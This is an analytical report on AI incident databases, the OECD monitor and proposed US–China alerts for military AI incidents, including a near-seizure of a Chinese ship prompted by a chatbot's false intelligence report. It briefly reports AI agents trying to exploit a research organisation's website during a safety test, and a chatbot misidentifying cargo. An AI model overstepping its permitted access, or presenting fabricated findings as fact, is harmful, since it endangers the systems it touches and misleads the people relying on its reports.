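# AI incident repositories and red-flag alerts between states for military and dual-use AI

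## Incident records, alerts and confidence-building measures

An AI incident repository is a standing collection of reports about events in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, kept so that others can search, count and learn from the cases. A red-flag alert is an urgent message from one state to another about a dangerous AI event, sent in time for the receiver to act or to avoid misreading what it sees. Both ideas were in use elsewhere before they were recently applied to AI. Airlines and hospitals share reports of accidents and near misses, and the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their leaders in 1963. The AI Incident Database, a public repository, opened in 2020. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" to Beijing for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to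 SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026).

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, American forces prepared to seize a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report had wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear components for Iran. CNN broke the story in September, citing unnamed sources, and other outlets relayed it. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, in the Chinese state-linked newspaper Global Times, gives the fullest retelling of how the error arose. An analyst in US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to combine open-source material with secret signals intelligence about the ship's manifest, then used AI again to write up the findings in a report that circulated within the military. Aircraft were in the air and a boarding party was getting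 ready when officials examined the report more closely and realised that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

CNN quoted one source as calling the report "entirely false" and saying that it "almost started a war". The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo* repeats both quotes. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. The episode is a serious allegation that the US government has not publicly confirmed in either account.

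Filing a record of the case can help make such errors rarer. The record would cover what the analyst asked, what information the chatbot had, which check failed and which one caught the error. It would be useful even a year later, and more useful alongside records of similar cases. The same event could also call for a warning to another state. If the boarding had gone ahead before anyone reread the report, officials in Beijing would have seen American forces take a Chinese ship on false grounds, and they would have had to guess whether Washington had made a mistake or invented an excuse. A message admitting the error within the hour might have settled the matter, which a database entry could not have done. Neither account mentions any such message, and the public learned of the episode only months later.

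### Incident, hazard and near miss

Filing the case requires deciding what kind of case it is, and the two most relevant definitions conflict. The AI Incident Database defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated" (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*), so an allegation or a near miss is enough. The database also has a category called "issue" for alleged harms that have yet to occur or be detected.

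The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, distinguishes between actual and potential harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as any event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and other legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to one of those harms but has not yet done so. The OECD explicitly counts near misses, events that would have caused harm but for chance or a late intervention, as hazards. Incidents and hazards can both occur before a system is deployed; for example, training a model on proprietary material can be an incident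 if it infringes copyright.

The Chinese ship case was a near miss, because a late intervention stopped the seizure. It is an incident under the AI Incident Database's definition, since near harm counts and CNN's sources allege it. Under the OECD's definition it is a hazard, because nobody was hurt and nobody took the ship. In a case the database's editors actually considered, a news story reported that slight changes to a street sign can fool machine-learning systems. They classed it as an issue rather than an incident because nobody had yet exploited the weakness. The OECD counts AI-related risks as hazards to the extent that they could lead to incidents, so the altered sign would probably be a hazard too.

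The OECD's main distinction puts an aborted military seizure in the same category as a known weakness in reading road signs, though the OECD also has a separate grade of "serious" hazard, which the seizure might well reach. The database separates these two cases but counts the aborted seizure together with events in which people died. Both choices are defensible, but the two systems' totals cover different things and can't be compared directly.

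The choice matters more for military cases than for most others. Between rivals, a near miss might have become an exchange of fire, so a rule that requires reports only after actual harm would miss the most instructive events. The definition also shapes the trigger, the agreed condition under which a state or company must or may send a report or an alert. *Name it to tame it*, the OECD's introduction to its definitions, presents them as a common reference for regulators that still lets each jurisdiction decide which incidents and hazards to address. That freedom is harmless when compiling statistics, but it would be a defect in an arrangement between two rival governments, since each has to know when the other will send a report or an alert.

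### How a record differs from a warning

The table compares the two uses of an event like the one at sea.

| | Incident repository | Red-flag alert |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning from many cases | Action on one case, or prevention of a misreading |
| Audience | The public, an industry or a military service | A particular office in another government |
| Speed | Weeks to years | Minutes to days |
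| Standard of proof | Enough evidence to classify the event; later correction is possible | Credible suspicion, often before anyone knows the cause |
| Cost of an error | A wrong count or a wrong lesson | Needless alarm if false; a rival left guessing if missing |

The row on proof presents most of the difficulty. An editor can wait for an investigation and amend an entry when it ends, but an alert loses value as the notification delay grows. This delay is the time between an event and the moment the affected party or government hears of it. An official who waits for certainty about a software fault could send the warning too late to be useful. Sending too early is also risky, because a government that receives repeated false alarms will take later alerts less seriously, and a badly worded message about a possible AI attack could itself cause a scare.

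Incident records and alerts depend on each other. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and a Berkeley research lab, argues that a hotline may work only between parties who share some view of the risks. Shared incident records are one way to build that view. The workshop's participants could not settle which model behaviours should count as an "incident" between states, or why a state would want to take part.

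### A malfunction taken for an attack

Diplomats would class shared incident records and alerts as confidence-building measures, which are steps states take to reduce mistrust and the risk of accidental conflict through information, notification or rules of conduct, without limiting weapons. The term entered diplomatic use with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed, on a voluntary basis, to exchange information about major military activities, notify each other of them and allow observers. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, traces the practice back to the 1963 hotline and the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the American and Soviet navies.

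In practice, confidence-building measures overlap with arms control. *Military confidence building measures*, a long list kept by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, includes limits on the weapons in use as well as hotlines and advance notice of missile tests. One item on the list, agreed procedures for handling accidental air or ground intrusions, is close to an AI alert. When an aircraft strays across a border, its government quickly admits the mistake so that the neighbour does not treat the flight as a raid.

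An AI alert would be meant to keep one state from mistaking another's system failure for a decision. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, gives the example of an autonomous system that fires on another country's forces. The victims would not know whether the shots were a deliberate signal from the other side's leaders or an accident. Commanders also face this uncertainty with human troops, who sometimes exceed their orders, but autonomy adds doubt about whether any human intended the act.

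*AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023) distinguishes two ways states can escalate unintentionally. Accidental escalation starts with a misstep or the incorrect use of a system. Inadvertent escalation starts with an intentional act that one state considers harmless but its adversary does not. The ship episode fits neither description neatly, because the seizure would have been deliberate and the Americans would hardly have thought it harmless. The mistake was in the belief that prompted it. This makes the case harder to explain away than a stray drone. To convince Beijing of its explanation, Washington would have had to admit that it nearly boarded a ship because of a chatbot's output, and perhaps to reveal something about its signals intelligence.

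Shoker and colleagues point to many crises in which misperception or miscommunication led to escalation that neither side wanted. Puscas notes that accidental wars have been relatively rare, because human leaders under great tension have tended to look for a way out. The ship incident supports both claims, since a machine's error got aircraft into the air and a human check stopped the operation. The historical record is therefore reassuring only as long as people keep the time and authority to make that check.

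### What AI adds to the problem

Horowitz and Scharre report that Chinese and American scholars have both voiced the fear that combat could become too fast for humans to control, with small errors growing into large ones before anyone intervenes. Some autonomous vehicles may also operate without a communication link, so a government may be unable to recall one and could only tell the other side that it has lost contact. An alert that had to pass through several ministries would be too slow to be of much use.

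The opacity of AI systems makes an alert harder to believe. A foreign navy can watch a drone boat turn towards its ships, but it cannot inspect the boat's software. The operators may not understand the behaviour either. CNAS warns that a system can follow its programming exactly and still do something its commander would never have ordered. It would be wrong to call that a malfunction, and an honest sender might have to say that it does not yet know what happened. In cyberspace, even the actor's identity may be in doubt. The think tank interface lists uncertain attribution and false-flag operations among the reasons unintended escalation happens easily there.

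A government generally knows where its own warships are, but it may depend on a company to tell it about an AI incident that warrants an alert. As Shoker and colleagues point out, private companies build most of the large general-purpose models. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* lists the lack of private-sector involvement, mistrust and competitive pressure as weaknesses of the proposed US–China arrangement.

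Finally, much of the relevant technology is dual-use AI, which is made for civilian purposes but can also serve military or other harmful ones. The chatbot in the ship episode may have been a commercial product, but it was not a weapon, so UN talks limited to specified weapons would not cover it. Dual use also complicates sharing. Horowitz and Scharre observe that helping a rival test its military AI properly could make that AI more effective, and a government has to decide whether it fears an adversary's reliable systems more than its unreliable ones. Sharing a detailed report of a failure and how it was fixed raises the same dilemma.

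### Transparency to whom?

"Transparency" can mean informing the public, one's own government or a rival state, and an arrangement that informs one of them may not inform the others.

Open repositories offer public transparency, but they can only index what becomes public. According to Shoker and colleagues, they still consisted mainly of journalists' investigations in April 2023. The ship case became public through leaks to a broadcaster. Because of secrecy, these records are likely to be thinnest for military AI.

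Governments learn about domestic AI incidents through regulators and reporting duties, and these reports can include details that a company would never publish. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) identifies seven choices in designing such a channel, including who submits and who receives reports, whether harm must already have occurred, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what the receiving body does next. A regulator may learn a great deal through a well-designed channel without the public or any foreign government being informed.

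Transparency to a rival state can cover much less, but it is politically the hardest kind to grant. Private messages help somewhat. Horowitz and Scharre argue that they let a government address exactly the audience it wants, with less pressure to save face. Shen Yi of Fudan University, whom Global Times interviewed about the ship, thought China and the United States could manage such crises without sharing core algorithms, military models or sensitive data. That seems right for a bare warning, but it is less clear how a rival could check an explanation without seeing some of the evidence behind it.

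An agreement to share information does not guarantee that states will share it or that they will be safer. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to exchange declarations every year, but Puscas describes their submissions as scant and inconsistent, partly because states lack staff and, more persistently, because they lack the will. Some of the errors are innocent but can still damage trust. India and China fought on their disputed border in 2020 despite having confidence-building agreements for it. Horowitz and Scharre think the agreements probably reduced the death toll, since both sides generally avoided firearms, but this is weak evidence because it relies on a judgement about what would have happened without the agreements.

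Three questions apply to any scheme that collects or transmits information about AI incidents: which of these audiences learns something new, whether it learns in time, and whether anyone can show that the knowledge made the next incident less likely or less dangerous.

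## The AI Incident Database and its uses

### From a spreadsheet to 6,173 reports

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, started the AI Incident Database as a spreadsheet in late 2018 because AI companies kept repeating the same mistakes and had no shared record of them. He modeled it on two existing systems. American aviation authorities file accidents and lesser incidents in a searchable database, with fields for the weather, the aircraft and the phase of flight. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly disclosed software flaw a number, so that engineers can refer to the same flaw.

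In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, presented at a May 2026 workshop of NIST, the US standards agency, McGregor (2026) recalled rejecting "accidents" and "failures" for the database's name because they leave out intended harm, and "vulnerabilities" and "hazards" because they do not describe events. "Incidents" was broad enough and still meant that something had happened.

The database opened to the public in November 2020 under the Partnership on AI, a body funded by technology companies and governed jointly by companies and civil-society groups. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) sets out the database's design. The AAAI, an association of AI researchers, published the paper in 2021. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a small non-profit, now runs the project.

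The size of the database can be counted in incidents or in reports. An incident is an event, and a report is a document about it, usually a press article. In 2020, incident 3, the crashes of Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners, had 18 reports, and the whole database held more than 1,000 reports on somewhat fewer than 100 incidents. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, counted over 3,000 reports on over 750 incidents. In a talk in May 2026, McGregor gave a figure of 6,173 reports. Incident numbers had reached 1470 by the start of that month, according to Atherton (2026) in *AI Incident Roundup*, so there were about four reports per incident. By mid-November 2026, incident numbers had passed 1800.

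### One entry from submission to label

On 9 November 2026, the first day of a trial service, a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, swerved left to avoid a large oncoming vehicle and struck a stone wall. Six passengers were aboard and nobody was hurt. The city suspended the service and published a notice that gave the cause as unknown. The AI Incident Database now lists the collision as incident 1825.

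An entry in the AI Incident Database starts when someone submits a link to a public document through a form on the website. Anyone can submit one, and the database's *About* page encourages people to do so whenever they are in doubt. In this case, the document was the city's notice.

A human editor then checks the submission against the database's definition of an incident. The project lists only two incident editors, McGregor and Daniel Atherton. An allegation is enough, so the bus crash qualifies even though the city had not yet established why the bus hit the wall.

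Next, the editors decide whether the event is already on file. The AI Incident Database's *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents* describes a tool they have for this, a neural network that reads the new text and returns the existing incidents closest to it in meaning. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes a newer method for the same job. The bus incident got its own number, 1825. If Toyooka later publishes the results of its investigation, the editors can add them as a second report under that number. McGregor wanted several reports per incident partly because people often disagree about what happened. In the Boeing case, people still dispute how much the technology and human error each contributed.

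Some fields are matters of record: the title, source, author, submitter and publication date of each report, and the date and number of the incident. Incidents originally had no titles, because descriptions change as people learn more and the companies and charities in the partnership would have struggled to agree on wording. They now have titles, many hedged with "reportedly" or "allegedly", and the editors revise them.

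Judgements about harm and cause come last, in separate sets of labels that the project calls taxonomies. Outside groups can write their own, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote one about harm. It separates tangible harm, such as injury or damage, from intangible harm, and actual harm from near misses. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy covers causes, and its annotators mark each technical explanation as "known" or "potential". Any explanation for the Toyooka bus would have to be marked "potential" until the city finished its inquiry. Labelling takes a lot of skilled work. In 2024 only 214 incidents had CSET labels and 188 had labels for goals, methods and failures, each under a third of the total.

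### Why the editors added issues and variants

Two years after the launch, the review queue had filled with submissions that were not incidents. One was a news story about a Chinese AI "prosecutor" said to press charges with 97% accuracy. The editors thought it would inevitably cause harm, but it had not done so yet. Another warned that deepfakes threatened online relationships but gave no specific case. Rejecting such stories would have lost useful warnings, so McGregor and colleagues introduced the "issue" category for them in 2022. Users can search issues and incidents together or separately. Paeth and colleagues plan to align the category with the OECD's "hazards".

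Variants address a different problem, the number of incidents. A variant is an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as one already in the database. McGregor and colleagues expected the spread of generative AI to make the number of incidents rise almost vertically, and no editor could write a separate entry for each false statement by a chatbot with millions of users. They also wanted to collect the inputs that had led to harm, because a large collection could become a standard safety test for later systems.

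Both categories affect the totals. Incident 711, for example, covers an American regulator's inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents, while other Tesla crashes have separate entries. A single entry can therefore cover anything from a scraped wall to many deaths.

### Hard cases

Paeth and colleagues searched the database for incidents that were hard to edit under their rules. Some were difficult to date. Dutch authorities, for example, wrongly accused families of childcare benefits fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components entered the process, and the harm has no obvious end, since many of the children went into foster care. The editors recorded the case as one incident, although they could have recorded a separate incident for each family. Disinformation campaigns raise the same difficulty. A single fake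 video of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, has its own entry, but a long Russian influence operation using AI has to be recorded as one continuing event.

Other harms have no identifiable victim. For example, YouTube's recommendation system allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result of the 2020 American election. This might have seriously affected society, but it is hard to say that it harmed any one viewer. The editors include such cases but admit that they are among the hardest to compare with others.

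Disputes over whether AI was responsible are even harder to settle, because they depend on whether the harm would have happened without the AI system, and often nobody can know that. Editors working from public documents rarely see how a system was set up. The company that runs it may not know either, because customers can change the system and logs may be incomplete or destroyed. Paeth and colleagues conclude that even mandatory reporting would leave gaps. They propose recording the uncertainty, as the "known" and "potential" markers do, and keeping the text that supports each label. Labels also depend on who applies them. CSET's team repeatedly rewrote its definitions and examples, which reduced disagreement between annotators but did not end it.

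### How the AIAAIC repository differs

The other prominent public collection is the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), both collections rely mainly on news and trade media, accept submissions from the public and provide their data for free. They differ more in what they record, and the table shows the main contrasts from a field-by-field comparison in *Why We Need to Know More* (Turri and Dzombak, 2022).

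| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC repository |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Beginning and ending dates | Year |
| Place | Location | Country |
| Parties | Developer, responsible party, other named entities | Operator |
| AI system | Functions, techniques, autonomy, type of user, data inputs | Purpose |
| Harm | Type, probable intent, near miss or not, lives lost, financial cost, severity | General issues and transparency issues |
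| Response to the harm | No field | No field |

The AI Incident Database has many more fields than the other repository, but most of the extra ones came from CSET's taxonomy, which covers only a minority of incidents. As a result, the number of lives lost is blank for many incidents.

Turri and Dzombak's main criticism applies to both collections, which record observable facts, such as the sector and the place, much better than underlying causes. Finding causes might require training data, model weights, or the system's retraining history, which news stories rarely contain. The empty row for responses is also a serious gap, because a reader who learns that a product failed wants to know what the company did next and whether it worked. The AI Incident Database introduced records of responses in December 2022.

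### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

Because human labels were scarce, the MIT AI Risk Initiative built the *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a large language model to label the database's reports. The model assigns each incident a type of risk, a cause and a severity score for each of ten kinds of harm. The tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, and one of its views sorts them by impact on national security.

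In an earlier version, the model tagged 51% of incidents as intentional. Of the 426 incidents that it attributed to malicious actors, 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Only 2% of incidents had occurred before the AI system was deployed. That figure probably reflects what gets reported more than how often AI fails before deployment, since journalists don't find out about a failure inside a laboratory unless the company discloses it. A government hoping for early notice of a dangerous model would learn little from such data.

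MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test of how reliably incidents can be labelled. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classified ten incidents independently, then discussed their differences and agreed on a joint answer. Eight language models classified the same ten. For severity, the team used a score on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, and large disagreements lower the score more than small ones. Before their discussion, the two reviewers scored 0.31 on severity, which is conventionally called "fair", and 0.56 on how risky each system was under the EU's AI Act. Four of the eight models did worse than chance on the AI Act task.

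The team then asked one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to suggest clearer instructions. With these, Opus 4.6 equalled or beat the human score on all five classification tasks. The test was lenient, partly because the researchers developed the new instructions on the same ten incidents they used for scoring, as they acknowledge. They also compared the models' answers with the reviewers' joint answers, while the human score compares two reviewers' first attempts with each other. Joint answers should contain fewer mistakes, so a model can beat the human score without being a better judge than either reviewer. The team plans a larger study and advises readers to treat the tracker's trends as indicative until then.

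The weak agreement between human readers matters more than the ranking of models. If two informed readers of the same file differ this much about how bad an event was, two governments could easily disagree about whether it was serious enough to require an alert.

### Matching old incidents to planned uses

A company planning to use AI would like to know which past incidents resemble its plan. Searching by product name works badly because a popular model accumulates incidents from many unrelated uses, and a relevant incident may involve a different company's model. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes a method from Trustible, a firm that sells AI governance software.

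For each past incident, Trustible has a language model write a short statement of the system's purpose, as someone might have written it before the system went into use. The model also reduces a company's description of its planned use to a statement of the same kind. Software converts both statements into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and finds the closest pairs. An incident in which a coding assistant produced unlicensed code would come up for a company planning a different coding assistant. Because the method needs only a statement of purpose, the company can keep the details of its system confidential.

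Kornilova and colleagues acknowledge that the database lacks incidents that drew no attention from the media or academics, so a search without matches does not mean that a plan is safe. They also note that the language model may misdescribe an incident's purpose. They do not report how often the matches were right or whether any customer changed a plan after seeing one. Kornilova works at Trustible, which sponsors the database but did not pay for the article.

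### Citations and changed behaviour

McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, reports that the database had more than 400,000 active users in 2025 and that central banks, companies and intergovernmental organisations are among those that rely on it. In November 2025, its servers sent out data equivalent to almost 80,000 copies of the complete database, though McGregor wonders whether some of that winter's visitors were AI agents.

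Researchers use the database as a sample of real failures. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) used all 874 incidents on file in January 2025. Two researchers independently sorted every incident into the kinds of failure that developers had named in interviews and a survey, to see whether developers' worries matched what goes wrong in practice. The MIT tracker's work has appeared in the *2026 World Disasters Report* and *Time* magazine, and the *Guardian* drew on the database's analysis for a report on deepfake fraud.

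The uses described so far are citation or analysis, and the strongest case that the database has changed behaviour comes from policy. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, writes that the project helped lay the groundwork for the OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents, and that the framework led to work on incident standards at the international standards bodies ETSI and ISO. If so, the database has changed how institutions plan to report failures, but this does not show that it has made any AI system fail less often.

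Most of the evidence that the database is useful for product review consists of hypothetical examples. *When AI Systems Fail*, the Partnership on AI's launch announcement, offers sensible examples of what users could do. In one, the manager of a recommendation system for children finds incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended unsuitable videos, and writes stricter requirements. In another, a risk officer at a social network that is about to add automatic translation searches for "translate" and finds incident 72, in which software translated a man's "good morning" as "attack them" and police arrested him. The officer then has the network label its machine translations clearly.

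McGregor also writes that the project's work has helped thousands of people build better and safer systems, but he gives no example. Neither he nor Kornilova and colleagues name a product that a company altered or withdrew because of an entry. Companies may well make such changes without saying so, since a manager who drops a risky feature has no reason to announce it. But for now, the claim that the database prevents repeated failures is plausible but unproven, and its supporters still rely on the example of aviation to make it.

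### What the press leaves out

Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, which charts the database's yearly totals, warns that reliance on public media probably leaves many incidents out. Journalists and editors also choose what to cover. Atherton's review of May to July 2026 shows how strongly an editor's choices can shape the data. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added to the database in those three months concerned Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Kosovo accounts for 14 of the 25 incidents in the group for political influence operations.

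The AI Incident Database contains a cluster of political deepfakes from Kosovo because reports about the country's election caught Atherton's attention, and he then searched back through the local press for earlier cases that foreign media had missed. The cluster does not mean that Kosovo had become the world centre of political deepfakes. The search was useful, but Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Anyone who downloads the data without reading his warning could easily make that mistake.

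The database as a whole depends heavily on Atherton. Its leaderboard lists 902 new incidents under his name, against 93 for the next named contributor. His reading makes the record far larger than it would otherwise be, but his languages and interests also affect what it contains.

Entries can also arrive late. One incident added in the summer of 2026 was a wrongful arrest after a facial-recognition match in Maryland in June 2021. A five-year delay is tolerable in a collection meant for learning, but any company that bought a similar system in the meantime could not have found the case there.

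However, "press reports" no longer quite describes the database's sources. Of the five newest reports on its home page in mid-November 2026, only one came from a news agency. The others were notices from the city of Toyooka, a hospital in New York, Slovenia's medical chamber and Epoch AI, a research organisation whose website AI agents had tried to exploit during a safety test. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that organisations now disclose some AI incidents themselves. Their notices can contain details that a reporter would not have had, but they are still public documents, which an organisation publishes only if it wants to or has to.

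### A national hub for the United States

In *Message Incoming*, a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) argue that the US government needs its own collection of AI incidents. They think databases built from media coverage probably capture a small fraction of incidents and are better suited to public accountability than to government analysis. They add that such databases last only as long as the organisations behind them keep funding them. McGregor's appeal for sponsors as hosting costs rose gives that concern some support.

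Croxton and colleagues propose a voluntary national hub, probably at NIST, with a legal basis and a budget of $10–25 million a year. They favour NIST because it does not enforce rules against companies. Companies, researchers and whistleblowers could report to the hub, and could give their names to its staff alone. The hub would use the OECD's definitions, so a laboratory could report that its model had a dangerous capability before anyone came to harm. Only government agencies would see sensitive technical details, and the public would get a less detailed version. Croxton and colleagues also suggest rewarding contributors with earlier or fuller access to the data.

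The hub would give the government information that newspapers could not, but it is doubtful whether companies would report voluntarily. Croxton and colleagues expect them to take part to build public trust, maintain good relations with regulators and improve safety across the industry. However, a company with a damaging secret has the most to lose by reporting it, and early access to other companies' reports may not make up for that.

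In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, addressed to companies and governments in June 2026, McGregor writes that he had always expected them to collect AI incidents too and share them. After eight years they mostly do not, and he blames liability law. A person suing for damages must show harm, and a company's frank internal account of how its AI system hurt someone could help prove it. In March 2026 a jury held Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and roughly two thousand similar lawsuits were pending. Companies do collect complaints and bug reports, but they avoid calling them incidents.

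McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements, in a form that does not add to the companies' liability. He presents this as what is achievable under present law. It might make one company's products safer, but it would not help competitors avoid the same mistakes, which was the database's original purpose.

He recommends that governments start more narrowly than Croxton and colleagues propose, with AI security incidents, in which someone attacks an AI system, because agencies already know how to share data about software flaws and companies see a benefit in it. Records of accidents would meet more resistance, since they could expose powerful firms to lawsuits. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the competing terms and move towards federal reporting, starting with voluntary steps.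 The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already require reports to authorities, but only for the most serious or safety-critical cases.

Starting with security is politically shrewd, but a hub for security incidents would leave out some of the events that matter most between states. It would have excluded the chatbot error that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship, because no one has reported that the chatbot was attacked and the error therefore counts as an accident. McGregor's partial answer in the NIST talk is that governments use AI extensively themselves, so they have their own reasons to collect reports of accidents, failures and malfunctions. A military service could begin with the errors of its own analysts and machines, without waiting for companies to volunteer reports.

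## Military AI in public and military repositories

Armed forces have little reason to report their AI failures to a public database, but some cases end up in one because journalists write about them. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects such stories automatically, usually within days.

### How the OECD monitor works

The monitor starts from Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". As of September 2025, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, about 1,000 events a day carried AI-related tags, and a small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, filtered out those that looked irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, then sorted the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events using a short summary of each.

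The models then classified the individual articles in the same way, and the most common answer became the event's label. An event first labelled an incident became a hazard if the models classified two of its three articles as hazards. Another model, o3-mini, wrote the title and summary from three articles in highly ranked outlets and filled in details such as the country and the type of harm. It also decided whether the event belonged with any of the ten existing entries closest to it in meaning.

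The process runs daily on events that are one to four days old. This makes the monitor far quicker than the human-edited AI Incident Database, but it collects articles about an event for only four days, and later ones are likely to end up in a separate entry. The model writes the summary when the entry goes online, often long before any investigation has finished. The OECD does not verify the articles' claims and warns of errors and omissions. Its overview gives two different figures for the monitor's output, around ten incidents and hazards a day and an average of 30.

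The OECD's monitor relies on the press even more heavily than the AI Incident Database does. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an analysis of the monitor's data, therefore sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. The OECD plans to add public submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions to the monitor.

### A hazard in which nothing had gone wrong

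In May 2025 the German defence company Helsing presented Lura, software that detects submarines by their sound. The British navy planned to use it on hundreds of SG-1 Fathom underwater drones, made by Blue Ocean, to track Russian submarines. The OECD's monitor recorded the news as a hazard under the title *UK Navy to Deploy AI-Powered System for Underwater Surveillance*. The entry's AI-generated summary notes that no incident has occurred and mentions possible misidentification or malfunction.

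The label follows from the OECD's broad definition of a hazard. The model's explanation was that an autonomous military system might contribute to escalation, damage to infrastructure or violations of rights. Almost any purchase of military AI would count as a hazard on that basis.

Each article in the entry has its own label and a short machine-written explanation. Of the first 24 articles, the model classified 20 as hazards, three as incidents and one as "complementary information". The three incident labels are wrong because the phrase "critical infrastructure" led the model to treat protecting infrastructure as a kind of harm. The OECD counts disruption of critical infrastructure as harm, but Lura's tasks include protecting undersea cables and pipelines. The final label was decided by majority vote, so the error did not affect it.

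The entry on Lura gives its maker, what it listens for and which navy wants it, with links to press coverage. Its explanations are inconsistent on other basic facts. According to one, the system is already deployed, while according to another it is in testing and about a year from deployment. A third describes the drones as intended to be armed, although most of the coverage is about surveillance. The entry doesn't include how often Lura mistakes another vessel for a submarine, how it performed in trials or what an officer must check before acting on a detection. The risks it lists are general ones about military AI, generated by a language model and not based on any test or malfunction. The entry gives useful notice that such a system is coming, but a naval safety engineer could learn almost nothing from it.

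A later entry is more troubling because its summary and explanation conflict. The summary of the OECD's *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks* (2026) covers mine detection in the Strait of Hormuz and a target recognition error that reportedly killed over 160 civilians in Iran. The explanation below it covers only a mine-detection contract and classifies the event as a hazard on the grounds that no actual harm occurred. The summary and the explanation probably drew on different articles. A researcher who relied on the explanation would record an event with over 160 reported deaths as only a potential harm.

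### The school in Minab

Those deaths were presumably the ones in Minab, in southern Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. President Trump at first suggested Iran was to blame, but weapons analysts identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have.

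The main cause also emerged quickly, though from unnamed officials. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible. The school building had once been part of the Iranian naval base next door, and officers at US Central Command had set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. An official gave The Intercept (2026) a similar account the same day.

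Two days later, the monitor published the OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026). Maven, a system made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 data sources and helps staff find and process targets. The AI-generated summary states as fact that Maven's "algorithmic recommendations" contributed to the attack and that more than 175 people died.

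The evidence that AI played a role is more complicated. Bloomberg later spoke to more than two dozen current and former US officials, and other outlets relayed its findings in October. According to officials familiar with the inquiry, some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to notice old or contradictory intelligence. That allegation differs from a claim that Maven recommended the school. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it. The Pentagon said in October that its investigation was continuing and that it had no updates, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

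In July, CNN reported a different account, which The New Arab relayed in *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Three sources told CNN that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform had urged staff to recheck old intelligence, and that officials had ignored them for the sake of "expediency". In the other account, staff waited for a warning that the software never gave. Both accounts could be true if they refer to different software, but a developer would draw opposite lessons from them.

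The monitor also split the war into several entries. The OECD's *AI-Powered Airstrikes Accelerate Lethal Decision-Making in Iran Conflict* (2026), dated 3 March, mentions Anthropic's model Claude and around 900 strikes. The OECD's *AI-Driven Targeting in Iran Leads to Civilian Harm and Raises Global Concerns* (2026), dated two days later, mentions Maven and over a thousand targets. With the entries on Minab and on mine detection, that makes at least four overlapping accounts of AI in one war, so the number of entries would be a poor guide to the number of separate failures.

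### Lavender and the drones of Ukraine

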